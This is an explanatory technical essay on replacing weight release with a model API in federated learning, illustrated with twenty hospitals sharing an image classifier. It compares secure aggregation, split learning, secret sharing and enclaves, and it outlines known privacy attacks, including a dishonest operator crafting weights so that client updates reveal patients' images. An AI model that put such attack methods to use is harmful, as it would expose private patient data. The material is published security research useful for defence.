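# Replacing parameter release with a monitored model API in federated learning

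## What clients receive in federated learning and what an API withholds

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties that don't want to share it. Each party, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server. The server combines them into a new version of the shared model, called the global model, and sends it out for the next round. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They intended it for phones, which hold private text and photos, but the clients can also be organisations. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, call the phone version "cross-device" and the version with organisations "cross-silo", which typically has 2 to 100 clients.

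In both versions, the data stays where it is, and every participating client receives the global model's parameters, or weights. These are the numbers, often millions of them, that determine how the model turns an input into an answer. Sending them to clients is called parameter release. Alternatively, whoever runs the server (the operator) can keep the parameters and offer clients a model API, a network service that answers permitted requests about the model.

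Suppose twenty hospitals share a classifier that labels medical images. Under the API, each hospital has 5 accounts, and each account may send 400 queries a day. Each hospital can therefore send 2,000 queries a day, and the federation's 100 accounts can send 40,000 in total.

### One round of federated averaging

The standard training algorithm, federated averaging, runs in rounds. At the start of round *t* the server holds parameters $W_t$ and picks the clients that will take part. With phones it samples a small fraction of the population; with 20 hospitals it can simply use all of them. It sends $W_t$ to each one. Client *k*, which holds $n_k$ training examples, starts from $W_t$ and runs gradient descent on its own data: it computes which way to nudge each parameter so as to reduce the model's errors, makes the nudge, and repeats, usually many times. It ends up with its own version of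 the model, $W_{t+1}^k$, and sends that back (or sends the difference from $W_t$, which carries the same information). The server then averages the versions, weighting each by the number of examples behind it:

$$W_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, W_{t+1}^{k}, \qquad n = \sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k$$

Here *K* is the number of clients in the round. A hospital with 10,000 of the federation's 200,000 images would have a 5% weight in the new model. The server sends out $W_{t+1}$ and the next round begins.

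In the original algorithm, clients have to download $W_t$ in the first step because they must all begin the round from the same parameters. There is no general reason to expect that averaging the parameters of two neural networks will give a good network. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition models on separate samples of 600 images. The average of the two was a bad model when they had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same parameters, it did better on the full training set than either of them. An operator who wants to withhold the weights therefore needs another way for clients to contribute, such as having them run only the first layers of the network or running the training inside protected hardware.

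The download gives clients more than a working model. A hospital that receives $W_t$ and then $W_{t+1}$ knows its own term in the sum above. If it also knows its share of the data, it can subtract that term to get the weighted total of what the other nineteen sent. It can do this every round without breaking any rules. *The Federation Strikes Back* (Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues, 2024), a survey of privacy attacks, lists the client as a possible attacker alongside the server because a client sees the global parameters change and controls what it uploads.

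### Four channels, of which an API closes one

Four kinds of information can cross the trust boundary, the line between parties that do not fully trust each other. Discussions of "putting the model behind an API" tend to conflate them.

| Channel | What it carries | With parameter release | With a model API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model download | Global parameters, from operator to client | Open in every round | Closed |
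| Update upload | Training contributions, from client to operator | Open in every round | Still open, perhaps in another form |
| Prediction requests | Images one way, answers the other | Stay inside the hospital | Cross to the operator |
| Records of use | Who asked what, and when | Stay inside the hospital, if anyone keeps them | Pile up with the operator |

The API closes the first channel, leaves the second mostly unchanged, and opens the last two. A hospital that holds the weights can classify images on its own machines without disclosing them to anyone, whereas a hospital with an API account has to send each image out, up to 2,000 times a day. This is a real drawback for a federation founded on the promise that patient data would stay in the hospital.

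An API does not necessarily close even the first channel. The W3C Federated Learning Community Group's *Federated Learning API v0.4*, a draft that is not a web standard, calls for device registration, authentication, encryption and access control. It also calls for endpoints from which clients fetch the current model state during training and download the finished model afterwards, so authorized clients still receive the parameters. A proposed design withholds the weights only if no permitted request returns them.

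The upload needs its own protection because updates reveal information about a client's data. Plain federated learning sends them to the server in clear text, as *DisAgg* (2026) notes. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a keyboard model, which commonly has at least one parameter for each word in its vocabulary. That parameter changes only if the user typed the word, so anyone who sees which entries of the update are not zero can list the words the user typed. A January 2024 blog post by NIST, the US standards institute, described attacks that rebuild training images from updates, in some cases almost perfectly.

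Secure aggregation is the usual remedy. It works because the server needs only the sum of the updates. In the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, each pair of clients agrees on secret random numbers, one for each parameter; one client adds them to its update and the other subtracts them. Suppose hospitals A, B and C have one-number updates of 12, 30 and 7, and all arithmetic is modulo 100. A and B agree on 41, A and C on 68, and B and C on 50, and the first hospital in each pair adds the number. The server receives 21, 39 and 89. It can learn nothing about a hospital's update from its number alone, but the three numbers sum to 149, which is 49 modulo 100, the same as 12 + 30 + 7.

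Most of the protocol's complexity comes from handling clients that drop out halfway and leave masks that no longer cancel. Clients share pieces of their secrets with one another so that enough survivors can rebuild a missing client's masks. A second mask on each update protects against a server that declares a client missing and collects the pieces when it already has the client's update. The number of clients that must finish depends on how badly the server might behave. The threshold is more than half if the server follows the protocol but inspects what it receives, two thirds if it may lie about who dropped out, and four fifths if it can also read the memory of some clients. For 20 hospitals, these thresholds are 11, 14 and 16.

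Avent and colleagues list two relevant weaknesses of secure aggregation. The server still sees the sum of the clients' updates in each round, which may leak information. The protocol also cannot ensure that a client's submission is well formed, so the mask that hides a hospital's patients from the operator will also hide a malicious update.

Even if clients' updates are perfectly masked, the trained model can still reveal their data. Neural networks often memorise some of their training data, and attackers have extracted it. NIST calls protection of the updates input privacy and protection of the trained model output privacy. The main tool for output privacy is differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit, epsilon, on how much one person's data can change what the operator releases. The operator typically caps the size of each client's update and adds random noise to the total. A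 smaller epsilon means stronger privacy, more noise and usually a less accurate model.

The unit that differential privacy hides is easy to get wrong with hospitals. The version that Avent and colleagues describe for federated learning hides all the records of one client. On a phone, the client is roughly one person. In the hospital federation, the client is a whole hospital, so this version would hide whether St Elsewhere took part at all. That is probably no secret, and hiding it among only 20 hospitals would take a lot of noise. The older version hides a single record, which is too little for a patient with six scans. Anyone who quotes an epsilon for such a system should say whether it applies to a record, a patient or a hospital.

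### Attacking offline and attacking through an account

Security researchers classify attackers by their level of access. Here, an attacker with white-box access has the model's architecture and weights, which are enough to compute gradients offline. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), uses "white-box" more broadly, for an attacker who also knows the training data. Ordinary federated learning gives every client white-box access. In the phone setting, an attacker may see only an outdated version of the model, because the server rarely picks the same phone twice. The 20 hospitals take part in every round, so their copies are never more than a round old.

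Anyone who holds the model's weights can attack it offline, without limit and unseen. The central change an API brings is that an attacker with only an account must send requests, which the operator can count, refuse and record.

Suppose a hospital's own hardware can run the classifier on 1,000 images a second. If the hospital has the weights, it could run as many queries as one account's daily API allowance in under half a second, and as many as the whole hospital's yearly allowance of 730,000 in about twelve minutes. Each run can also yield the gradient, which shows how the output would respond to a small change in every pixel at once. Through the API, the hospital sees only the answer. The crudest way to recover the same gradient for one colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is to change each of its 150,528 values in turn and query the model again, which takes about 75 days at 2,000 queries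 a day. A serious attacker would use a better method that needs far fewer queries, but the operator can still measure and limit them.

Passwords are a familiar parallel. NIST's *Authenticators and Verifiers* notes a significant gap between what a password must withstand offline, where an attacker has stolen the password file and can guess at full speed, and online, where the login page limits the rate of guessing. A password must be much longer to survive an offline attack. NIST's current rules accordingly require services to limit failed login attempts.

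A query limit protects a model API less well than an attempt limit protects a login page. A failed login is easy to recognise and gives the attacker almost no information beyond ruling out one guess. A model API answers every permitted query, every answer reveals some information about the model, and a query sent as part of an attack can look just like a query about a patient. The operator also can't cut the 400-a-day limit to five, as a login page might, because honest users need more queries than that.

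A hospital is also a better-equipped attacker than the term "black-box" suggests. It has thousands of correctly labeled images of the kind used to train the model, and it may well know the architecture. Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers with such partial knowledge as gray-box, between black-box and white-box. An operator who tests the system only against an outsider with an account and no data is not testing for the attacks a hospital could carry out.

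The timing of the switch to an API also matters, because an operator can revoke API access at any time but cannot recall parameters it has already released. If the federation released parameters for two years before the switch, every hospital may still have the last version it received, and the API then withholds only what has changed in the model since that version.

### Where the question comes from

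The survey by Avent and colleagues has two short passages on threats from outside the server, which contain both the case for hiding a federated model from the clients who train it and the main doubt about doing so.

In a passage on training, the survey notes that typical systems let clients see each successive version of the model, and it sketches two ways to prevent this. In the first, each client trains inside an enclave, a hardware-isolated area whose contents the machine's owner is not meant to read or alter. The server checks that the right code is running there, then sends an encrypted model that only the enclave can open. In the second, the server encrypts the parameters under a scheme that allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, and the client computes its update without decrypting them. The survey acknowledges obstacles to both. Many client devices have no enclave, or one too weak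 for training. Computing on encrypted numbers required a great deal of computation for deep networks. The server also holds the decryption key, so it can read each client's update unless something forces it to add the updates together before decrypting them.

The other passage is about protecting the model from theft and misuse after training. Without the parameters, an adversary may find it harder to search for inputs that make the model misbehave. Enclaves are again one option. Encryption helps less, because a device needs the decryption key to use the answers on its own, and giving it the key defeats the purpose. The remaining option is for the developer to take part in each prediction, for instance by keeping the parameters. That is in effect the model API, and Avent and colleagues briefly mention its drawbacks, which are delay, bandwidth use, and no predictions for a device in airplane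 mode.

The paper warns that keeping the parameters hidden may not protect them, since research has shown that an adversary with access only to a prediction API can reconstruct them in many cases. It leaves open what further protection would help for a model on millions or billions of devices.

Twenty hospitals are an easier case in that the operator knows all of them by name and can tie each request to an account and each account to an institution. They are also a harder case because, according to the same survey, an attacker who controls one phone among millions may be insignificant, while one who controls a single organisation in a small federation can have enormous impact and can take part in every round.

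## Choosing when to withhold the model and how clients then train it

An operator who wants to withhold the parameters from clients must first decide when to start. The easier option is to train as usual, sending the model to clients in every round, and put only the finished version behind the API. This changes neither the training software nor the accuracy. The harder option is to withhold every intermediate version as well, which requires a different training method.

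### What clients already hold when training ends

The easy option withholds almost nothing from the 20 hospitals, since their copies are never more than one round old. Late in training, a round usually changes the model little, which is often why the operator stops. A hospital can also make up some of the difference by training its copy further on its own images.

Drawing a random sample of clients in each round helps less than one might expect. Suppose a federation has 1,000 clients and the server picks 100 for each round. A given client misses any one round with probability 0.9, so the chance that it received at least one model in the last 50 rounds is

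$$1 - 0.9^{50} \approx 0.995.$$

On average, only 5 of the 1,000 clients would have received nothing in that time. The chance that a client received the model in the last 10 rounds is still 65%, and 100 clients hold the version from the last round.

When each round draws 1,000 phones from a million, a given phone is less likely to have received a recent version, with only a 4.9% chance of having received any of the last 50. But a thief can take the model from any phone that receives it. Someone who enrols 1,000 phones has a 63% chance of getting the newest version in any one round, and can wait for the next round if that fails.

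Withholding only the finished model still makes sense if the operator trains it further after the last federated round, for example on its own data, so that it differs from the model clients already have. It also makes sense if the people the operator wants to keep out were never clients. Otherwise, the operator has to withhold the weights from clients while they are helping to train the model. Methods for doing this differ in what a client sends, what it receives and what it keeps afterwards.

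### Running only the first layers

Split learning cuts the network in two. Each hospital runs the first few layers on its own machines, and the operator runs the rest. In one training step, the hospital passes a batch of images through its layers and sends the result, a block of numbers called features, to the server, usually along with the correct labels. The server passes the features through the remaining layers and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the answers are. It then works backwards to update its own layers and sends the hospital the gradient at the cut, meaning how the loss would respond to a small change in each feature. If *h* stands for the features and $\theta$ for the parameters of the hospital's layers, the hospital needs

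$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h}\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial \theta}.$$

The server supplies the first factor, and the hospital computes the second. When training ends, the hospital has only the front layers, so it cannot classify an image without the operator.

Hospitals that don't want to send labels can keep the last layer as well as the first ones, which leaves the operator with the middle of the network and doubles the number of messages per step. In the simplest version of split learning, the hospitals take turns training. Split federated learning lets them train at the same time. After each round, a server averages their front layers, as in federated averaging, and sends the average back to all of them, so the parameters of those layers are still released.

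The operator has to choose where to cut the model. The first layer of a standard ResNet, a common family of image networks, turns a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels into 64 maps of 112 by 112. These maps contain 802,816 numbers, more than five times as many as the image. If the operator cuts right after this layer, it keeps nearly the whole model, but it may well be able to rebuild the image from the features it receives. A deeper cut usually makes the features smaller and less like the image, but it gives each hospital more of the model.

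An early cut also creates a lot of traffic. At 4 bytes per number, the features of one image take up 3.2 MB. A hospital with 10,000 images would upload 32 GB for each pass through its data and download another 32 GB of gradients. Under federated averaging, sending a network with 25 million parameters takes 100 MB each way per round, however many passes the hospital makes in that round.

### Training with forward passes only

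The returned gradients are a weakness of split learning. They give a dishonest client more information for copying the operator's layers than answers alone would. Paranjape, Sikder and colleagues (2024) point out in *Federated Black-Box Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation* that the gradients can also expose training data. Their method, BlackFed, keeps the split network but sends no gradients back.

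The hospital then has to improve its layers by trial and error. It nudges all of its parameters at once in a random direction $\Delta$, a list of +1s and −1s, and sees what happens to the loss. Then it nudges them the opposite way. With *c* for the size of the nudge, the standard form of the estimate is

$$\hat g = \frac{L(\theta + c\,\Delta) - L(\theta - c\,\Delta)}{2c}\,\Delta.$$

This takes two forward passes, regardless of the number of parameters. The estimate is noisy, but that is tolerable because the hospital's part has only two layers. The operator has full access to its own layers and trains them with ordinary gradients. In BlackFed, one client trains its front end for ten epochs (passes through its data) while the server's layers stay fixed. The server then trains for ten epochs while the client's layers stay fixed, before the next client takes its turn.

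When clients take turns training, one client's data can make the server's layers worse for the previous client. Paranjape and colleagues therefore have the server save a copy of its layers after each client's turn and use that copy whenever the same client asks for a prediction. With 20 hospitals, the operator would run 20 versions of the model.

BlackFed's tests included segmentation, where the model outlines objects in an image and is scored from 0 to 1 by how far the predicted and true outlines overlap. On street scenes from 18 cities, treated as 18 clients, the average score on other cities' images was 0.74 with BlackFed, compared with 0.44 for models trained alone. Results were much worse on the dataset most like the hospital case, which has images of colon polyps from six medical centres. On their own test images, the centres averaged about 0.50 with BlackFed, 0.59 when each trained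 alone and 0.68 with ordinary federated averaging. Joining BlackFed halved the score of the centre with the worst result, from 0.52 to 0.26, so a hospital in that position would do better not to join.

How much computation a client avoids depends on the network. With DeepLabv3 on the server, a client does 26.6 billion operations per forward pass, against 353.6 billion if it ran the whole network. With the much smaller SegFormer, it still does 5.1 billion out of 7.5 billion. Clients also have to share their hand-drawn outlines with the server, and Paranjape and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether an attacker could use these to recreate the images.

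Forward-pass training uses up queries quickly. A two-sided estimate on a batch of 8 images takes 16 queries, so under the running example's limits an account could make 25 training steps a day and a hospital could make 125. An operator who wants hospitals to train this way has to give training a separate, much larger query allowance.

Researchers have applied the same idea to large language models that clients can reach only through a provider's API. Agrawal, Mertel and Mayer (2025) describe several such methods in *Position*. In Fed-BBPT, each client trains a small model that generates prompts for the large one. The client sends these prompts to the API together with its private text, computes a loss from the answers and adjusts the small model by trial and error. A server averages the clients' small models and sends the average back. In FedTextGrad, each client uses written feedback to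 improve a written prompt, without a small model, and the server summarises the clients' prompts into one.

Neither method trains the model behind the API. The clients together build a prompt or a prompt generator, and each client gets a copy. They send their private text to the provider at every step. Both methods can adapt an existing model to a task, but they do not replace federated training for a federation that wants to improve its own model.

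### Exchanging predictions

Clients can also share what they have learned by exchanging predictions. In federated distillation, each hospital trains its own complete model, which can have any architecture. All the hospitals also have the same set of images, which need no labels and contain no private data. Each hospital runs its model on these images and sends the predictions to the server. The server averages them and trains the global model to reproduce the averages. In most versions, the server then sends the averages back, and each hospital trains its own model on them before the next round.

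Sending the predictions takes little bandwidth, about 200 kB for 5,000 images with 10 possible labels. Finding suitable images is harder, because they must resemble the hospitals' own scans closely enough for the predictions to be informative, which is difficult for a rare disease, for example.

Distillation keeps the global weights on the server but does little to keep the model's abilities there. Model extraction also works by training one model on another's answers, so an operator who returns the averaged predictions helps every hospital build a copy. Each round gives a hospital 5,000 answers, as many as it could get from the API in two and a half days. An operator concerned about copying should not return the averaged predictions, so that hospitals send in their own predictions and benefit only through the API.

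### Sending secret-shared data to several servers

In all the methods so far, the operator can read the global model. With secret sharing, parties can train a model that no single party can read. Say a hospital wants to split a pixel of value 137 between two servers, with all arithmetic modulo 1,000. It sends a random number, 812, to one server and 325 to the other. The two add up to 1,137, which is 137 modulo 1,000, but each share alone is a random number.

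Two servers can add shared values without any contact, because each adds up its own shares. Multiplication is harder. Ghoflsaz Ghinani and Sadredini (2025), in *FuSeFL*, set out the usual trick. Before they start, the servers need shares of two random numbers, *a* and *b*, and of their product *c*. To multiply *x* by *y*, they reveal to each other only the differences $e = x - a$ and $f = y - b$, which look random, and then use

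$$xy = ef + fa + eb + c.$$

With *x* = 6, *y* = 7, *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, the differences *x* − *a* and *y* − *b* are both 4, and the sum is 16 + 8 + 12 + 6 = 42. Each multiplication requires fresh random numbers and an exchange between the servers, and training a neural network requires an enormous number of multiplications.

*WW-FL* (Marx, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) builds a federation this way, in three layers. At the bottom, clients split their training examples into shares and send one to each server in a local cluster. In the middle, each cluster trains the current model on its clients' pooled examples. At the top, a few global servers average the clusters' models and send the result back for the next round. The parameters stay in shares throughout, including when they move between layers.

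Predictions work the same way. The client sends shares of its query, the cluster computes shares of the answer, and the client combines them. This is a model API whose operators see neither the query nor the answer, as long as the servers in a cluster don't pool their shares.

In WW-FL, training data leaves the device in secret-shared form. No single server can read it, but the servers of a cluster could reassemble every image if they all colluded. Marx and colleagues acknowledge that this departs from the usual idea of federated learning. They expect users to accept it because the data stays in a "trust zone", such as three institutions in the user's own country (for example, the police, a court and a private company) that the user does not expect to conspire. Ghoflsaz Ghinani and Sadredini object that uploading whole datasets contradicts the founding principle of federated learning. They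 add that hospitals and banks have plenty of computing power, so they do not need to outsource the training.

The arrangement has advantages for clients with weak devices. In the tests, an average client uploaded 3.31 MB in total over 500 rounds and could disconnect as soon as it had sent its data. Clients never handle the model during training, so a malicious client can tamper only with its own training examples. Clients that the operators trust with the model can still train locally as usual and send secret-shared updates, so a federation could mix the two arrangements.

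This protection adds computation and traffic for the servers. Marx and colleagues simulated 1,000 clients with 200 images each. Each round involved 100 clients, split evenly into 10 clusters. The model was LeNet, a small network for recognizing handwritten digits. One iteration in one cluster, with five passes over the data, took 315 seconds and 5.28 GB of traffic between servers. Local training without encryption took 0.07 seconds, so the secure version was about 4,500 times slower, if the two figures cover the same workload. Averaging the ten clusters' models took only 0.023 seconds, so training accounts for nearly all the time.

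The 500 rounds took 43.83 hours and required 26.45 TB of communication. The time is almost exactly 500 times 315 seconds because the clusters work in parallel. A single cluster doing all the work would have needed 437.57 hours.

On photographs of ten kinds of object, a larger network reached 85.68% accuracy after 500 rounds, compared with 65.95% for plain federated learning. Marx and colleagues attribute the gain to training on ten clients' pooled data. However, they ran this comparison without encryption, and the timings are for LeNet, not the larger network.

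WW-FL is still unproven as a way to train a large medical classifier. The hospitals' images have 150,528 values each, compared with 784 for a digit image. Even if their images were as small as the digits, one such cluster would need nearly nine hours per round for a federation with 200,000 images. The test machines had graphics cards from 2015, so current hardware would be faster, but it wouldn't reduce the traffic.

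### Training a model that the client cannot read

FuSeFL moves the computing back to the hospitals. Two servers each hold one share of the global model. In every round, one server sorts the hospitals into pairs, and each member of a pair receives one share of the model. Each hospital also splits its training data into two shares, keeps one and gives the other to its partner. The pair then trains the model together on the shares, using the multiplication trick above. Each hospital returns its share of the result to a different server, and the servers average all the pairs' results without combining the two shares of any result.

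A hospital therefore holds half of a secret-shared model and half of its partner's secret-shared data, and cannot read either. But the two partners could collude, and together they hold everything. Ghoflsaz Ghinani and Sadredini guard against this by keeping partners anonymous. A server that everyone has to trust routes all their traffic and reshuffles the pairs in every round, avoiding pairs that seem likely to collude, such as clients under common ownership.

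Anonymity offers little protection among 20 hospitals. If the pairing were random, two colluding hospitals would have a 93% chance of being paired at least once in 50 rounds. They wouldn't need to be told when they were paired, because they could add their shares after each round and check whether the result classified images. The servers should also split the model separately for each pair. Otherwise, any hospital with the first share and any hospital with the second could together recover the model.

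Ghoflsaz Ghinani and Sadredini report that, with 16,000 clients, FuSeFL trains up to 13.6 times faster than AriaNN, an earlier secret-sharing system in which the server trains jointly with each client, and up to 9.6 times faster than WW-FL. The advantage comes from the computing power that each new pair of clients adds, so it would be much smaller with ten pairs. FuSeFL also spends about 32 times as long as WW-FL on communication. The experiments again used digit recognition, on one four-core machine. The design assumes that clients follow the protocol and has no defence against poisoning.

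Older systems in this family encrypt the model instead. In Poseidon (2021) and Hercules (2023), each client holds part of a jointly created key, so the clients can compute on the encrypted model but can decrypt it only together. This avoids one weakness of the encryption scheme Avent and colleagues sketched, in which the server held the whole key.

Marx and colleagues collected figures that show why these systems did not become practical for large models. A Poseidon client needed up to 314 GB of storage to train a three-layer network on digits. Hercules reduced this to 4.9 GB, but it took 40.73 hours to train a small network on photographs with 50 clients, and the network reached only 54.3% accuracy. Because the encryption can handle only additions and multiplications, both systems replace some of the network's functions with polynomials, which reduces accuracy.

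Enclaves could avoid most of this overhead, because training inside an enclave uses ordinary arithmetic on unencrypted numbers. Before the operator sends the encrypted weights, it checks the code through remote attestation, a signed hardware statement of what is running in the enclave. The training program also has to encrypt its update, so that the hospital can forward it but not read it. A hospital that could read the newly trained version would have a working model.

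An enclave at the hospital can also classify images without connecting to the operator. The images then never leave the hospital, but the operator can't count the queries, so a query limit works only if the program in the enclave keeps count and stops when it reaches the limit.

Missing or weak enclaves are a serious obstacle on phones, though an enclave too small for the whole network can still hide part of it, as in the Pelta design. A hospital can buy a suitable server, but it then has physical possession of that server for years, so the operator relies on the chip maker to keep the hospital out of the enclave.

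### Reasons to release the weights anyway

Each of these methods makes training slower, less accurate or dependent on a new party, and hospitals can no longer do things that require having the weights.

Querying the model through an API is slower than running it locally. With a limit of 2,000 queries a day, a hospital needs five days to re-read an archive of 10,000 images with a new version of the classifier. On its own hardware, at 1,000 images a second, it would need ten seconds. Network delay hardly matters for a report due the next day, but it does matter for a tool that has to keep up with live video during an examination. At 25 frames a second, such a tool would also use up the hospital's daily allowance in 80 seconds.

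An API can also go down. One that works 99.9% of the time is unavailable for nearly nine hours a year, and all 20 hospitals lose access at once. A hospital with its own copy can keep using the model when the operator's server or the hospital's internet connection fails. It can also keep using an old version that it has tested, whereas an operator can replace the model behind an API overnight.

Hospitals differ in their scanners and patients. A hospital that has the weights can adapt the model by training the last layers a little longer on local images, but through an API it can adapt only what the operator allows. BlackFed's separate copy for each client shows that an operator can offer similar adaptation, though the operator then decides how and when it happens.

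Withholding the weights also makes independent inspection harder. A hospital or outside researcher who has the weights can run as many tests as they like, including those that need gradients, without anyone else knowing what they are testing. With only an API account, they can make a limited number of queries and have to take the operator's word that the model they tested is the one in use.

Agrawal and colleagues make several of these points in arguing that research on federated tuning of language models should focus on open models. They assess how keeping different parts of a model closed affects the aims of federated learning. In their view, closed weights or a closed architecture severely damage clients' privacy, because private data has to go to the provider. Both also damage clients' autonomy, because the provider decides which training jobs may run. A restrictive licence damages autonomy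 but not privacy, and closed pre-training data makes no difference to these aims.

Agrawal and colleagues also consider the case for closed models, which often perform better, need no expensive hardware on the client's side, are easy to use and come with safeguards that the provider maintains. They answer that tuned open models can catch up, that running a model locally is sometimes cheaper, and that attackers get past providers' safeguards with a few simple prompts.

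Their argument concerns a language model owned by an outside company, so only part of it applies to the hospitals. Whether open or closed models perform better is irrelevant here, since the hospitals would use the same model either way. Autonomy is less of a worry if the hospitals jointly control the operator. The privacy argument does apply, because with a plain API images keep leaving the hospital for as long as the system is in use. Secret-shared queries or an enclave can reduce that exposure, with the drawbacks described above.

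There are also good reasons to withhold a model, since it may have been expensive to develop and can leak information about the patients in its training data. But the operator should be able to say which of these it is worried about. Differential privacy directly addresses leakage about patients, and it also works with released weights. If the worry is that a member might sell the model, a contract among 20 named hospitals may be enough.

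### Who holds the weights in TuneLab

It can be hard to tell from the outside whether a system withholds its weights. In the press release *Lilly launches TuneLab platform* (2025), the drug company Eli Lilly announced a service that gives biotech firms access to models trained on its research data. In return, the firms contribute training data through federated learning. Lilly described the platform as "hosted by a third-party", which sounds like a model API.

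Two days later, Buntz (2025), in *Lilly launches TuneLab, sharing AI drug-discovery models with biotechs*, reported that, according to Lilly, the firms run the models on their own infrastructure. They can fine-tune the models there and send back only the updates. Drug Discovery News adds that Lilly combines the updates and redistributes the improved version. On this account, TuneLab looks like ordinary federated learning, with Lilly repeatedly sending the model to clients.

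Both descriptions can be true, because a third party can host the coordination while the models run on the firms' own machines. Buntz identifies the third party's software as Rhino Federated Computing's platform, and Rhino says TuneLab is built on its technology. Carahsoft's *Reduce the time to cross-site data collaborations with Rhino Health*, a reseller's page, says that one part of the platform runs behind the data holder's firewall and a cloud service hands out the tasks. NVIDIA's *Industry Use Cases* describes another network on the same platform, the Cancer AI Alliance, whose member centres do exchange model weights.

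Another supplier, Tamarind Bio, now hosts and runs the prediction service for TuneLab2.0, with a separate private area for each member firm. Rhino continues to run the federated learning. A firm may therefore get predictions from a hosted service and still receive the model for training.

None of this proves that the firms can read the weights. A model that runs on a firm's own machine could be encrypted or inside an enclave, and a private area on a hosted service could be open or closed to the firm. In its press release, Eli Lilly promises not to directly expose the firms' data or its own, but makes no such promise about the parameters. Judging a system like this requires knowing who can read the model's files and the memory of the machine that runs it, during both training and prediction.

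### Comparing the designs

For the 20 hospitals, enclaves look like the most promising way to withhold every version of the model, since the hospitals have server rooms and the images can stay on site. Split learning is the fallback if the operator is allowed to see features and the network can carry the traffic. If neither is acceptable, releasing the weights under a contract is probably better than using a secure method that has only worked on handwritten digits.

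| Design | What the client holds | What the service returns | Main cost | Suitable setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter release throughout | Every version it received | The model itself | No control over copies | Members trust one another, or need to work offline |
| API for the finished model only | The last version it received | Predictions, after training | Little protection from former clients | Keeping out people who were never clients |
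| Split learning | The front layers | Gradients at the cut; later, predictions | Heavy traffic; features may reveal images | A few well-connected organisations |
| BlackFed | A two-layer front end | Loss or predictions, no gradients | Many forward passes; poor results on polyp images | Experiments, with a trial against local training first |
| Distillation | A complete model of its own | Averaged predictions, or nothing until the API opens | Needs suitable shared images; returned answers help copying | Clients with different architectures |
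| WW-FL | Its own data, after sending out shares of it | Secret-shared predictions | 315 s per cluster iteration for a small digit model | Weak devices, small models, servers that won't collude |
| FuSeFL | One share of the model and of its partner's data | New model shares each round | Heavy communication; partners must not collude | Many clients with their own computing power |
| Poseidon and Hercules | An encrypted model and part of the key | Encrypted results | Storage, time and lost accuracy | Small models with no trusted server |
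| Enclave on the client | Encrypted weights it cannot open | Encrypted new versions; predictions can be local | Suitable hardware, and trust in its maker | Organisations with their own servers |

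## Deciding what the operator must now be trusted with

When an operator stops releasing the weights, the hospitals have to trust it with more. The table compares parameter release with a model API, assuming secure aggregation of the updates and no further protection on the API. Here, "alter" means to change something in a way that affects people who rely on it.

| Asset | Operator, parameter release | Operator, model API | Hospitals, parameter release | Hospitals, model API |
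|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global weights | Reads and alters | Reads and alters, unseen | Each reads them and can alter its own copy | No access |
| Training data | No access, though updates may reveal it | Depends on the training method | Each reads and alters its own | Each reads and alters its own |
| Updates | Reads and alters the sum | The same, or features or predictions instead | Each reads and alters its own, and can work out the others' total | Each reads and alters its own, unless an enclave encrypts it |
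| Query inputs | No access | Reads and alters | Each reads and alters its own | Each reads its own, and alters it only before sending |
| Answers | No access | Reads and alters | Each computes its own | Each reads its own |
| Logs of use | No access | Reads and alters | Each keeps its own, if any | Each has only its own notes |

"Operator" includes the administrators, the cloud company whose machines the operator rents, anyone who breaks in and any court that can order disclosure. *When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2021) counts rogue employees among the attackers it considers.

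The biggest change is in the query inputs. At full use, the operator would receive 200,000 images in five days, enough to fill a training set, and they would come from current patients. The answers are sensitive too, because a list of one clinic's positive results is a list of diagnoses, even if only the account and the time of day hint at who the patients are.

Hospitals could run the first layers themselves and send features instead of images, but that offers limited protection. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Split Learning* (2025) describes how a server can exploit features at prediction time, either by passing them forward through a network to infer facts about the input or by passing them backward through an inverted copy of the client's layers to rebuild the input. Hospitals would therefore have to apply any protection before sending the features.

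### Checks that require the weights

Hospitals that hold the weights can confirm that they all have the same model. Each computes a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if any parameter changes, and they compare the results over the phone. With an API, they can only send the same test images and compare answers. If the operator had altered one hospital's model so that it gave different answers on 1% of images, a test with 100 random images would miss the change 37% of the time. An operator who recognised the test images could also run them through the unaltered model.

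Hospitals with the weights can also examine a model before they train it. This matters because an operator can design weights that make the resulting updates reveal patients' images.

### Altered weights that expose training images

Even an honest model's update can contain an exact copy of an image. Take a network whose first layer is fully connected, which means it computes $y = Wx + b$ from the pixels *x*. For a single image, the gradients for row *i* of *W* and for the matching entry of *b* are

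$$\nabla_{W^i} L = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y^i}\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b^i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y^i}.$$

If three pixels have the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 and the derivative is −3, the update contains −0.6, −1.5, −2.7 and −3. Anyone who reads the update can recover the pixels by dividing each of the first three numbers by the last.

With a batch of images, the gradients add up and the division gives only a mixture. In early attacks on other kinds of network, the attacker makes up an image, computes the update it would cause, and adjusts the image until that update matches the real one. Zhao, Luo and Ding did this in *Deep Leakage from Model in Federated Learning* (2022), using only the loss function and the weights before and after a client's training. They compared the directions of the two updates, not the lengths, so they did not need to know the client's learning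 rate. Such attacks became much less effective on larger batches. According to *Robbing the Fed* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2021), the best attack of the time recovered 28% of the images from a batch of 48.

Fowl and colleagues then showed how a dishonest operator could separate the images in a batch. The operator adds a layer to the front of the network. Every row of this layer measures the same property, such as average brightness, but has a different threshold. A row's gradient includes only the images brighter than its threshold. Subtracting the gradients of two neighbouring rows cancels the images brighter than both thresholds and leaves those between the two. If exactly one image is left, the division above returns a perfect copy of it.

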